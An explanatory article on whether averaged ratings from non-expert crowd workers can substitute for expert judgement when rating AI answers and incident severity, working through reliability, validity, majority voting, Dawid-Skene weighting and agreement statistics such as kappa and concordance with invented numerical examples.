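# Can non-expert crowd ratings replace expert judgement in AI evaluation and incident reporting?

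## What does it mean to use a crowd in place of experts?

A program can check whether a chatbot added two numbers correctly, but most developers still want human ratings of the quality or danger of its medical advice, if only to check automatic ratings. Specialists give the best-informed ratings, but they are few and expensive. Many research teams and companies therefore recruit members of the public online, have several of them rate the same item, and take the average. The usual defence is that this average agrees with specialists about as closely as specialists agree with each other.

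In 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT whether Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, interacts with verapamil, a drug that lowers blood pressure. ChatGPT answered that nobody had reported an interaction. But the two together can push blood pressure too low, according to PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023). That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the problem of rating such answers remains. Suppose someone needs this answer rated for harm and can afford either one pharmacist or twenty online workers.

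The pharmacist knows the interaction or knows where to look it up. Most of the twenty workers presumably do not, and a false answer may contain nothing to alarm them. A hidden harm is one that a reader can recognise only with knowledge of the subject. Averaging the twenty ratings will smooth out individual slips, but it cannot supply a fact that none of the workers knows.

### Where the ratings go

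The best-known crowd ratings in AI are preference votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and how the votes feed a widely cited leaderboard. Arena (2026), the company behind the site, reports more than 82 million votes.

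Other ratings are used as safety labels. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of judgements about harm, 100 people recruited through the platform Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts. Developers also need ratings for test sets, the fixed collections of items on which they score a model. The medical test set in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses 12,747 annotations from 29 board-certified physicians, who judged whether particular actions would help or harm a patient.

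An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Databases of incidents often include severity scores. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of MIT's incident data with 30 severity scores for each of 1,498 incidents, on a scale from 0 to 5. A human panel would need a long time to assign all 44,940 scores.

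People turn to crowds mainly because there is too much material for experts to rate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, identified 15,555 health conversations in ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in four countries; roughly one in five received a high-risk rating. In *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), people took three to five minutes to fact-check each pair of chatbot answers. At that pace, one reader would need 780 to 1,300 hours for the health conversations, and a pharmacist who looked up every drug would probably need longer. Thomson (2026) calls domain experts "an expensive, low-throughput resource". Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot about 50 common medicines, but experts evaluated only a subset of 20 questions.

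*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends crowds for collecting preferences on a large scale, often as the only feasible option. But it calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for detecting harmful outputs or evaluating medical advice.

### Raters, standards and two kinds of quality

A crowd rater is someone a study recruits to rate items on a subject in which they have no training or professional experience. An expert rater has such training or experience. Both terms depend on the item, so a pharmacist is an expert rater on verapamil but a crowd rater on a tenancy contract. The crowd average is the mean of several crowd raters' scores for one item, or their majority vote if they are choosing between categories.

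Published studies use "expert" more loosely. Chiang and colleagues used graduate students at Berkeley as the experts who checked Arena votes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts its 58 human labelers as experts because most were graduate students and so "more skilled than average crowd workers". Being a graduate student may be enough for deciding which of two answers follows an instruction better, but it isn't a qualification in drug safety.

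The loose distinction between crowd and expert matters when researchers pool ratings from different sources. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduces JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 rated items, to test how well large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) reproduce human ratings. Professional translators rated some of its machine translations, while non-experts rated the plausibility of replies in telephone conversations. One of its safety datasets, DICES, has crowd ratings for one part and both crowd and expert ratings for another.

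On items with graded scores, every model agreed more closely with the non-experts than with the experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features of a text, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. The expert and non-expert datasets also cover different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a claim that a method "agrees with human judgement" is hard to interpret without knowing whether those humans were experts.

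A study's reference standard is the set of ratings it checks other ratings against. These ratings usually come from experts, and they can be wrong. Some studies have the experts base their answers on written sources. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists looked up the answers to 76 Thai questions about medicines in drug references and guidelines. They did this before anyone put the questions to a chatbot, so that the chatbots' answers could not sway the pharmacists.

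Reliability is the extent to which repeated ratings of the same item give the same result. Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what it is meant to measure; *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same idea to whole AI tests under the name construct validity. Ratings can have the one without the other. With invented numbers, on a harm scale from 0 (none) to 4 (death), the Paxlovid answer might fare like this:

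- Twenty workers on Monday give an average of 0.3, and twenty other workers on Friday give 0.3 again.
- A pharmacist with an interaction database open gives 3.

The workers' average is as repeatable as anyone could wish, and it is wrong both times.

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) describes a quality score that researchers in Leipzig built for chatbot advice on drug doses for elderly patients, whose kidneys often work poorly. Raters applying the score in a pilot agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.971. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance; 1 is perfect.) The team therefore let a single pharmacist score all 1,600 answers. But the score's correlation with the median rating of an expert panel was only 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The high kappa shows that different people use the score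 in the same way, but it remains fairly unclear whether the score captures what the panel meant by a good answer.

### The substitution claim

The argument for replacing experts with a crowd is rarely written out in full. Reconstructed, it goes:

1. Expert ratings are a sound standard for the quality in question.
2. The crowd average agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other.
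3. The agreement found on the tested items will hold for new ones.
4. Therefore the crowd average may replace the experts' ratings.

Published work mostly compares agreement rates. In the Chatbot Arena study, for example, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled contests between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and two weaker models, and had two experts judge the same answers without seeing the models' names.

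| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd agrees with each expert | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, by crowd | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, by each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

They concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and put the remaining gap down mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The two rows differ more than that summary suggests. Against Llama the crowd fell 12 to 17 percentage points short of the experts' agreement with each other. Against GPT-3.5 it matched one expert better than the other expert did. Part of the reason is that the bar had dropped: the experts themselves agreed ten points less often. This is an awkward feature of the argument. The more experts disagree, the easier it becomes for a crowd to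 do "as well as" they do, and the weaker the grounds for treating their ratings as a standard at all. (The Arena figures also concern single votes. An average of several voters per contest might have done better.)

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the same standard to an AI model that classifies incident reports. It treats the agreement between pairs of human raters as the model's "achievable ceiling".

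A study with only one expert can't compare the crowd's performance with the level of agreement between experts. In *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) had one nurse practitioner label medical questions from Reddit and the replies of two AI systems. They had three crowd workers label each item in a subset. There was also no second expert whose labels could reveal the nurse's errors.

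The step from tested items to new ones gets the least attention. *ExpGuard* (2026) is a good example, although a group of AI models, not a crowd, did the initial labelling. The test set has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. For lack of resources, experts verified only the finance items, where agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses). The researchers treated this as a reason to trust the medical and legal labels too, which make up well over half of the set. They may be right, but recognising a dangerous prescription takes different knowledge from recognising a fraudulent investment scheme, so the finance figures can't establish that the other labels are accurate.

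Each premise can fail while the others hold. A crowd could agree perfectly with experts who share a mistaken belief. The experts could be reliable, but the crowd's ratings might not be close to theirs. Or a crowd could match reliable experts on a hundred everyday questions about headaches and then get the first question about verapamil wrong.

### Ranking, labelling and finding the urgent cases

How much a failure matters depends on what the ratings are for. The least demanding use is ranking AI systems. Arena gives each model a strength score and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. It then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Careless votes mostly pull win rates towards 50% without changing which model ranks higher. In the table above, the crowd disagreed with an expert on roughly a quarter of the contests, but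 the crowd and the experts picked the same overall winner in both pairings.

A ranking goes wrong when voters' errors favour one system. In 2026 Arena began offering a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking, arguing that people find factual correctness hard to judge and that verifying claims by hand is slow. After checking more than two million claims, the company found only a weak correlation between how much people liked a model and how accurate it was. Most of the models that voters liked best scored lower as accuracy was given more weight, which more votes would not have revealed.

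Labelling single items requires greater accuracy, because each label has to be right by itself. Having a quarter of the labels wrong may not change a leaderboard's order, but it may still ruin a test set. Crowd reliability also depends on what the label records. When Abercrombie and Rieser pooled the labels of three workers, agreement with the nurse (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.32 to 0.79 for the risk of a reply, but only from 0.42 to 0.58 for the seriousness of a question. They thought crowds might be reliable enough to sort medical from non-medical text, but that grading risk takes expertise.

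Some teams avoid the problem by asking experts and non-experts different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated the accuracy and potential harm of AI answers to patients, while ten laypeople rated how understandable, usable and trustworthy the same answers seemed. The health evaluation in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) excluded generalists from the safety ratings.

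Deciding which items need urgent attention is different again, because almost everything depends on a few rare cases. Overall agreement can be high even when all of them are missed. Abercrombie and Rieser ran into this problem with an automatic classifier trained on the nurse's labels. It sorted about 87% of the questions correctly, but of the 90 test cases that the nurse had called serious or critical, it labelled 89 "non-serious" and one "non-medical". A crowd that rated nearly everything harmless would score similarly well overall.

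One advantage of crowds over experts is that they can read every answer and pass the suspicious ones to a specialist. Experts commonly review only a sample, and *First, do NOHARM* objects to this practice because a sample cannot systematically catch failures that are severe but rare. Screening by a crowd helps only if the answers it does not pass on are safe, so we need to know how many dangerous answers the crowd marked harmless. Counting them requires someone with the relevant knowledge.

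## Why does averaging improve non-expert ratings, and what can it not repair?

Someone who rates an AI answer for harm can go wrong in ways that are peculiar to that person, say by misreading the question or clicking the wrong number. Such slips differ from rater to rater, and they make up the random error. Other mistakes are common to everyone, as when none of the twenty workers has heard of the Paxlovid interaction. These make up the shared error. A simple model puts the two together:

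rating = true value + shared error + random error

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Suppose each rater's random error has variance v, and the errors are independent. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n raters' errors has variance nv. Averaging divides that sum by n, which divides its variance by n² and leaves v/n. With twenty raters, the random error in the average has a twentieth of the variance of a single rater's.

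Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the raters share. If that error adds s to each of n ratings, it adds ns to their total and therefore s to their average, however large n is.

Statisticians often use "true score" to mean something other than the true value. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, define it as the expected score over infinitely many repetitions. They warn against confusing it with "Platonic Truth", because any systematic bias stays in that average. In the model above, their true score is the true value plus the shared error.

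### A worked example

Suppose the true harm values of a large set of items have variance 1. Each expert adds random error of variance 1 and, for simplicity, no shared error. The correlation between two sets of ratings is their covariance (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Two experts have only the true values in common, so their covariance is 1. Each expert's ratings have variance 2, so the product of their standard deviations is 2 and the correlation is 0.50.

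Crowd raters are noisier. Their random error has variance 3, and their shared error has variance 0.5. One crowd rater's total variance is 4.5, which gives a correlation with an expert of 1/√(4.5 × 2) = 0.33. Averaging twenty of them cuts the random part from 3 to 0.15 and the total to 1.65. The correlation with an expert rises to 1/√(1.65 × 2) = 0.55, so the crowd average correlates with an expert more strongly than a second expert does.

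A real study usually has to stop there, because nobody knows the true values. In an invented example we can look them up:

| Ratings | Correlation with one (other) expert | Correlation with a second panel of the same kind and size | Correlation with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd rater | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Six crowd raters, averaged | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Twenty crowd raters, averaged | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
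| Unlimited crowd | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| One expert | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two experts, averaged | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Three experts, averaged | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

So a crowd can beat an expert, since twenty workers reach 0.78 against the true values and a single expert reaches 0.71. The usual test, which checks whether a crowd average agrees with an expert as well as a second expert does, is also sound within limits. In this model, a crowd passes exactly when its total error is no larger than one expert's, and six workers are enough to pass.

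But the test compares the crowd with only one expert. Averaging two experts halves their random error to 0.5, which equals the error that crowd members share, so even an unlimited crowd is only as accurate as two experts. The crowd may be the better choice if the realistic alternative is one overworked specialist, but recruiting more raters cannot make it as accurate as a panel of three or more experts.

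The correlations also don't show which items the crowd misjudges. A shared error of variance 0.5 could consist of modest misjudgements on every item, or of no shared error on 49 items out of 50 and an error of five standard deviations on the last one. Hidden harms would look more like the second case. They also fit the model less well, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the true values, whereas overlooking a hidden harm lowers the ratings of items whose true harm is high.

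### Spearman's two formulas

In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula that predicts how much reliability a longer test gains. Their articles appeared next to each other in the same journal, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, recounts. The formula works equally well for a larger panel of raters. If single raters correlate with each other at r, the average of n raters has a reliability of

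nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula assumes equally reliable raters. Two crowd raters in the example correlate at 1.5/4.5 = 0.33, so the average of twenty should have a reliability of 0.91, which matches the table. A second crowd of twenty would therefore give nearly the same averages.

However, the formula counts everything the raters have in common as signal, including their shared error. The experts in the example have no shared error, so their correlation with the true values equals the square root of their reliability (for three experts, √0.75 = 0.87). The same calculation for the twenty workers gives √0.91 = 0.95, far above their actual correlation of 0.78. Revelle and Condon treat this square root as an upper limit on validity, so low reliability guarantees poor validity.

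Spearman's other formula, from 1904, corrects a correlation for unreliable measurements. Random error makes two sets of ratings look less related than they are, because independent errors inflate both variances without adding to the covariance. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warns that merely collecting more observations doesn't help. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For mental traits in brothers, it raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.81.

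The statistician Karl Pearson, who had collected the data, was furious. He called the formula "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations above 1. Spearman replied that such values could arise from sampling error.

In the worked example, the corrected correlation between the twenty workers and an expert is 0.55/√(0.91 × 0.50) = 0.82, which is also the correlation an unlimited crowd would achieve with the true values. Because this is below 1, the crowd and the experts would not be measuring quite the same thing even without random error. The raw comparison of 0.55 with 0.50 is less informative and makes the crowd look better than the experts.

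This reading assumes that the experts share no error. If they held the same false beliefs as the crowd, and so had the same shared error of variance 0.5, two experts would correlate at 0.60, twenty workers would agree with an expert at 0.74, and the corrected correlation would be 1. All three figures would be higher than before, but the crowd would be no more accurate, and each expert's correlation with the true values would fall from 0.71 to 0.63.

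In 1910, Brown objected that measurement errors are not really random. According to Traub, Spearman answered that his correction applied only to "accidental" errors, not "regular" ones, and that an investigator who found linked errors should design a better experiment. That still seems right, and someone has to find out by other means whether the errors are independent.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic theorem about majority votes between two options in 1785. It has two conditions:

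- Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- The voters' errors are independent.

Under these conditions, the probability that a majority vote gives the right verdict rises towards 1 as the group grows, provided the group has an odd number of members to avoid ties. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters and 83% of the time with twenty-one.

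When each worker's chance of being right, p, is below one half, a majority vote is less accurate than a single worker. With p = 0.4, a majority of twenty-one workers is right only 17% of the time. Voting can also lose knowledge that only a few workers have. If one worker in ten would recognise a certain drug interaction, a group of twenty-one has an 89% chance of including at least one who notices it, but less than one chance in 500,000 of including a majority who do, so the vote will almost always miss it.

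Workers may meet the first condition on average, since they may be right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this isn't enough. Voters who judge the same item also share its evidence and circumstances, so their errors become independent only once we hold those circumstances fixed. That limits us to particular kinds of item, and on some of these the evidence misleads nearly everyone. The two conditions are therefore hard to justify together, because independence is plausible for narrow classes of items and better-than-chance judgement for broad ones.

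Suppose workers judge 95 items out of 100 correctly with probability 0.8, and the other five, which are hidden harms, with probability 0.1. Their average accuracy is 76.5%, well above one half. As the crowd grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches 95% overall but falls from 10% towards zero on the five hidden harms. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call the independence condition "notoriously violated", prove a theorem on which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Large crowds can be better than small groups on the whole set and still be worse on the items that matter most.

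### Where shared errors come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that raters who never meet can still make the same errors, because common causes can push them in the same direction. When harms are hidden, the most obvious common cause is missing knowledge. Press coverage can be another, since people who have all read the same alarming stories about self-driving cars may all overrate the next minor crash. A confident, fluent answer may also reassure most of the people who read it.

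Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers found crowds did worse when participants could communicate, presumably because their errors were no longer independent. Recruiting people with different backgrounds should help, since they are less likely to make the same errors, but it won't help much when a rating depends on a fact that hardly anyone outside pharmacy knows.

Raters can share an error even when their beliefs are true. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 artworks. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of estimating above $30,000, but the panel's majority did so only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues suggest that the professionals leaned towards low prices because they knew expensive works were rare. This is sensible for one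 person, but a vote counts the same background knowledge once for every voter. Raters who know that most chatbot answers are harmless could miss harmful ones in the same way.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A plain average gives the one pharmacist in a crowd the same weight as everyone else. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind. In outline, the method works like this:

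1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each rater gives each label to items of each true category.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each true label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, each possible label's probability is proportional to a score, which is how common the label is multiplied by each rater's probability of responding as they did if that label were true. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful. Rater A flags 90% of harmful answers, B and C each flag 10% of them, and all three wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If A flags an answer and the others don't, the score for "harmful" is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.073, and the score for "harmless" is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.041. The probability that the answer is harmful is therefore 0.073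 / (0.073 + 0.041) = 64%, even though the majority called it harmless.

The Dawid-Skene method can have a large advantage over majority vote when raters differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial. The simulated raters missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three raters per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. In a separate simulation without the adversarial raters, the advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

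The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once we know the true label. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, calls this assumption "dubious" because clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify borderline patients in the same way. She simulated groups of three or four observers, some of whom shared errors. The method typically underestimated those observers' error rates and overestimated the independent observers' rates. This suggests that if a crowd contained one pharmacist and many workers who shared errors, the method would overestimate the workers' accuracy and underestimate the pharmacist's.

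Newer versions of the model allow for correlated errors, but they need enough data. Three raters choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so they supply seven independent numbers. The basic model already has seven unknowns (how common the condition is and two error rates for each rater), which leaves nothing to check for shared errors. Four raters supply fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room. But if every rater makes the same mistake on the same items, the ratings look just as they would if everyone were right, so the mistake can't be detected from the ratings alone.

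The method is still useful despite these problems. A simulation study of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible. Researchers can also add outside information. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, fixed some labels in advance from a trusted subset and set the method to trust its in-house experts from the start. This can correct an error that the crowd shares, but only by relying on the experts.

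### Asking what others will answer

Prelec and colleagues take a different approach, which can work on a single question and needs no record of anyone's accuracy. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high, and because the actual share is lower, the method selects "no". Weighting the votes by confidence would not have worked, because both sides were about equally confident.

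Across 490 items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On state capitals, with respondents from MIT and Princeton, the reduction was 48%. On general knowledge it was only 14%, partly because people mostly predicted nearly even splits, so the method could rarely overturn the majority. The general knowledge study was the only one to use online crowd workers, and it had just 39.

The surprisingly popular method is attractive for detecting hidden harms because it can select the answer of a small informed minority. Suppose two workers out of twenty know that an answer is dangerous and predict that 10% will call it harmful, while the other eighteen predict 3%. The average prediction is 3.7% and the actual share is 10%, so "harmful" is the surprisingly popular answer. But when predictions are this low, a single careless click (5% of the vote) could also make "harmful" surprisingly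 popular. The proof that the method works assumes an infinite number of ideally rational respondents, so it gives little assurance that a panel of twenty can withstand careless clicks.

Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't go beyond the information its respondents have. If two workers know about verapamil, their answer may beat the other eighteen votes. If none of them knows and nobody clicks "harmful" by mistake, that answer gets no votes, so it can't be more popular than predicted.

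## Which statistics measure agreement between a crowd and experts?

The measured agreement between a crowd and experts depends on the statistic used. Suppose experts rate the severity of five incidents as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the crowd averages are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The crowd ranks the incidents in the same order as the experts but underrates all except the mildest. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order, is 1.00, while Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which also accounts for differences between the ratings, is 0.57.

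| Statistic | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 20% | How large the disagreements are |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | Differences in average level and spread |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | Everything except the order |
| Area under the curve (AUC) for the two severe incidents | 1.00 | Everything except whether severe incidents outrank the others |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC), consistency | 0.80 | Differences in average level |
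| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.63 | Whether the crowd's scores are too high or too low |
| Lin's concordance | 0.57 | Whether the crowd's scores are too high or too low |
| Severe incidents that the crowd scores at 4 or more | 0 of 2 | False alarms |

### Scores on a scale

The Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line, whatever the line is. In the example, each crowd average is exactly half the expert rating plus 0.5, so the correlation is perfect. This is useful because anyone who knew the rule could recover the expert ratings by doubling the crowd averages and subtracting 1. But working out the rule requires expert ratings, and without it, thresholds set for expert ratings don't suit the crowd averages. A company that investigates every incident scoring 4 or more would investigate neither of the severe ones if it used the crowd averages.

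Rank correlations use only the order of the items. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, while Kendall's counts how many pairs of items the crowd and the experts put in the same order. Both can work poorly on short scales. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Correlation* (2024) that if raters score 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 items must share a score, and that statisticians disagree about how well rank correlations handle so many ties.

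Lin's concordance coefficient measures how close the scores come to being identical:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of expert ratings + variance of crowd ratings + (difference in means)²)

In the example, the covariance is 1, the variances are 2 and 0.5, and the means differ by 1, so the coefficient is 2/3.5 = 0.57. The coefficient falls if one side scores higher on average or uses a wider range, but its value alone doesn't show which happened.

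A Bland-Altman plot shows the difference between the crowd's score and the experts' score for each item, plotted against the mean of the two. The limits of agreement are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and about 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences follow a bell curve. In this example, the average difference is −1 and the limits run from about −2.5 to 0.5. The plot would also show that the crowd's error grows steadily with severity, from 0 for the mildest incident to 2 for the worst, which the average and limits alone don't reveal.

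The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen severe item gets a higher crowd score than a randomly chosen non-severe item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, both severe incidents outrank the other three, so the AUC is 1. A cut-off of 2.5 would separate the two groups perfectly, but a high AUC doesn't mean the cut-off in use is a good one.

The AUC can also show a failure that is hard to see from concordance. Suppose experts score 100 chatbot answers for harm, giving 49 of them a 1, 49 a 3 and two a 5. The crowd matches the experts on the first 98 but gives the two most dangerous answers a 1, because nobody recognises the danger. Concordance is 0.85, the Pearson correlation is 0.86, and the limits of agreement run from −1.2 to 1.0. The AUC for the two dangerous answers is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

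### One rater or the average of many

The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. There are several versions, and they can give very different values for the same data. For one rater:

- Consistency: V(items) / (V(items) + V(error))
- Absolute agreement: V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

V(raters) is the variance that arises because some raters are harsher than others across the board. Consistency ignores this variance, which is fine for ranking AI systems if every rater rates every system. When a score triggers an action, absolute agreement matters, so V(raters) has to be counted. To get the ICC for the average of k raters, we divide V(raters) and the error variance, V(error), by k.

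If the consistency ICC for one rater is 0.20, the average of twenty raters has an ICC of 20 × 0.20 / (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 0.83, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Both figures describe the same raters, so a paper that reports "an ICC of 0.83" should state whether it applies to one rater or to the average. The higher figure shows that the average is stable, but it doesn't measure agreement with experts because the calculation uses no expert ratings.

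The ICC also depends on which items researchers choose. With an item variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, the single-rater ICC is 0.20. If the researchers leave out the obviously harmless and obviously terrible items, and the item variance falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.06 even though the raters and their errors are the same. Adding easy items raises the ICC. Correlations and concordance also depend on the choice of items, so values from different test sets are hard to compare.

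### Categories and rare harms

When raters choose between categories, the simplest statistic is the percentage of items on which the two sides agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the crowd and the experts agree, and p_e is the share we would expect if each side used its labels as often as it does now but assigned them at random.

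Suppose an expert reads 1,000 answers and calls 10 of them (1%) severe. A crowd that calls everything safe agrees with the expert on 99% of the answers. The expected agreement is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so kappa is 0. The table compares this crowd with two others:

| Crowd | Severe answers caught | False alarms | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 0.00 | 0.98 |
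| Flags 10 answers | 5 of 10 | 5 | 99.0% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Flags 58 answers | 8 of 10 | 50 | 94.8% | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Elangovan and colleagues explain that Randolph's kappa assumes all labels are equally likely by chance. With two labels, p_e is therefore always 0.5, which gives the crowd that found nothing a kappa of 0.98. A reader who sees only "kappa" needs to find out which version was used.

Cohen's kappa correctly shows the first crowd's weakness, but it can still mislead. The third crowd would probably be the best for screening, since a specialist would have to read only 58 answers to find eight of the ten severe ones. Yet its kappa is less than half the second crowd's, because kappa gives false alarms and missed severe answers equal weight. The number of severe answers caught and the number of false alarms are more informative here than any single coefficient.

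Kappa also depends on how common severe items are. If half the answers were severe and the third crowd still caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, its kappa would be 0.75 instead of 0.22. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (*Cross-replication Reliability*, 2021) note that many complaints about interpreting kappa arise when some categories are much more common than others, which is typical of high-stakes judgements about rare events.

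There are several extensions of kappa:

- Weighted kappa is for ordered categories and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With squared distances as weights, it is the same calculation as Lin's concordance, so it gives 0.57 for the five incidents. It also counts rating a 5 as a 3 exactly as heavily as rating a 1 as a 3, although the first error is presumably worse in a safety test.
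- Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by averaging over all pairs of them. If researchers put twenty crowd raters and two experts into one calculation, 190 of the 231 pairs consist of two crowd raters and only 40 of a crowd rater and an expert. The result mostly measures how well the crowd agrees with itself.
- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It copes with missing ratings and works for categories, ranks or numbers. For the five incidents, with squared distances, it is 0.55.

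Alpha treats raters as interchangeable. That is reasonable within a crowd, but when researchers compare a crowd with experts, they are testing whether the two are interchangeable. Elangovan and colleagues add that agreement statistics are designed to detect random errors, not systematic ones, so crowd raters can have a high alpha and still share a large error.

Papers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are conventions. The third crowd above would move from "fair" to "substantial" if only the mix of answers changed, and the crowd that missed both dangerous answers in the earlier example would be "almost perfect" on weighted kappa.

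Wong and colleagues think the usual requirement of a kappa of at least 0.6 is too strict for subjective work. Kappas for ratings of the toxicity of online comments, for instance, run from 0.2 to 0.4. They also worry that researchers who can't meet the standard have stopped reporting reliability.

### When noisy items make agreement look good

A crowd's agreement with experts can more easily match the experts' agreement with each other when the experts often disagree, as the Chatbot Arena figures suggested. Elangovan and colleagues measured a similar effect with an AI model in place of a crowd. They used a dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the people's majority label with the majority label from repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 3, a 2024 model.

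Overall, alpha was 0.72 between the model and the human majority, slightly above the 0.70 between individual people. This advantage came from the difficult items. On the 16% of items with the least human agreement, alpha was 0.37 between the model and the majority but only 0.04 between people. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, alpha was 0.83 between the model and the majority and 1.00 between people.

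The agreement of 1.00 is guaranteed because the researchers selected those items for being unanimous. The model's 11% disagreement with the unanimous labels is more informative. A study of crowds could run the same check by reporting how often the crowd contradicts experts who all agree. On items that split the experts, even random labels can seem to perform well, because two experts who choose different labels have no agreement with each other, and a third label cannot agree with them any less than that.

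### Comparing two groups of raters

Wong and colleagues developed cross-replication reliability for cases where two groups rate the same items. It keeps agreement within each group separate from agreement between the groups:

1. Each group gives at least two ratings per item, and the researchers compute kappa within each group.
2. They form every possible pair that has one rater from each group, and measure how much these pairs disagree about the same item.
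3. They divide this by the average disagreement when the two ratings can come from any items, and subtract the result from 1. This is the cross-kappa.
4. They divide the cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two internal kappas. This normalised value adapts Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements.

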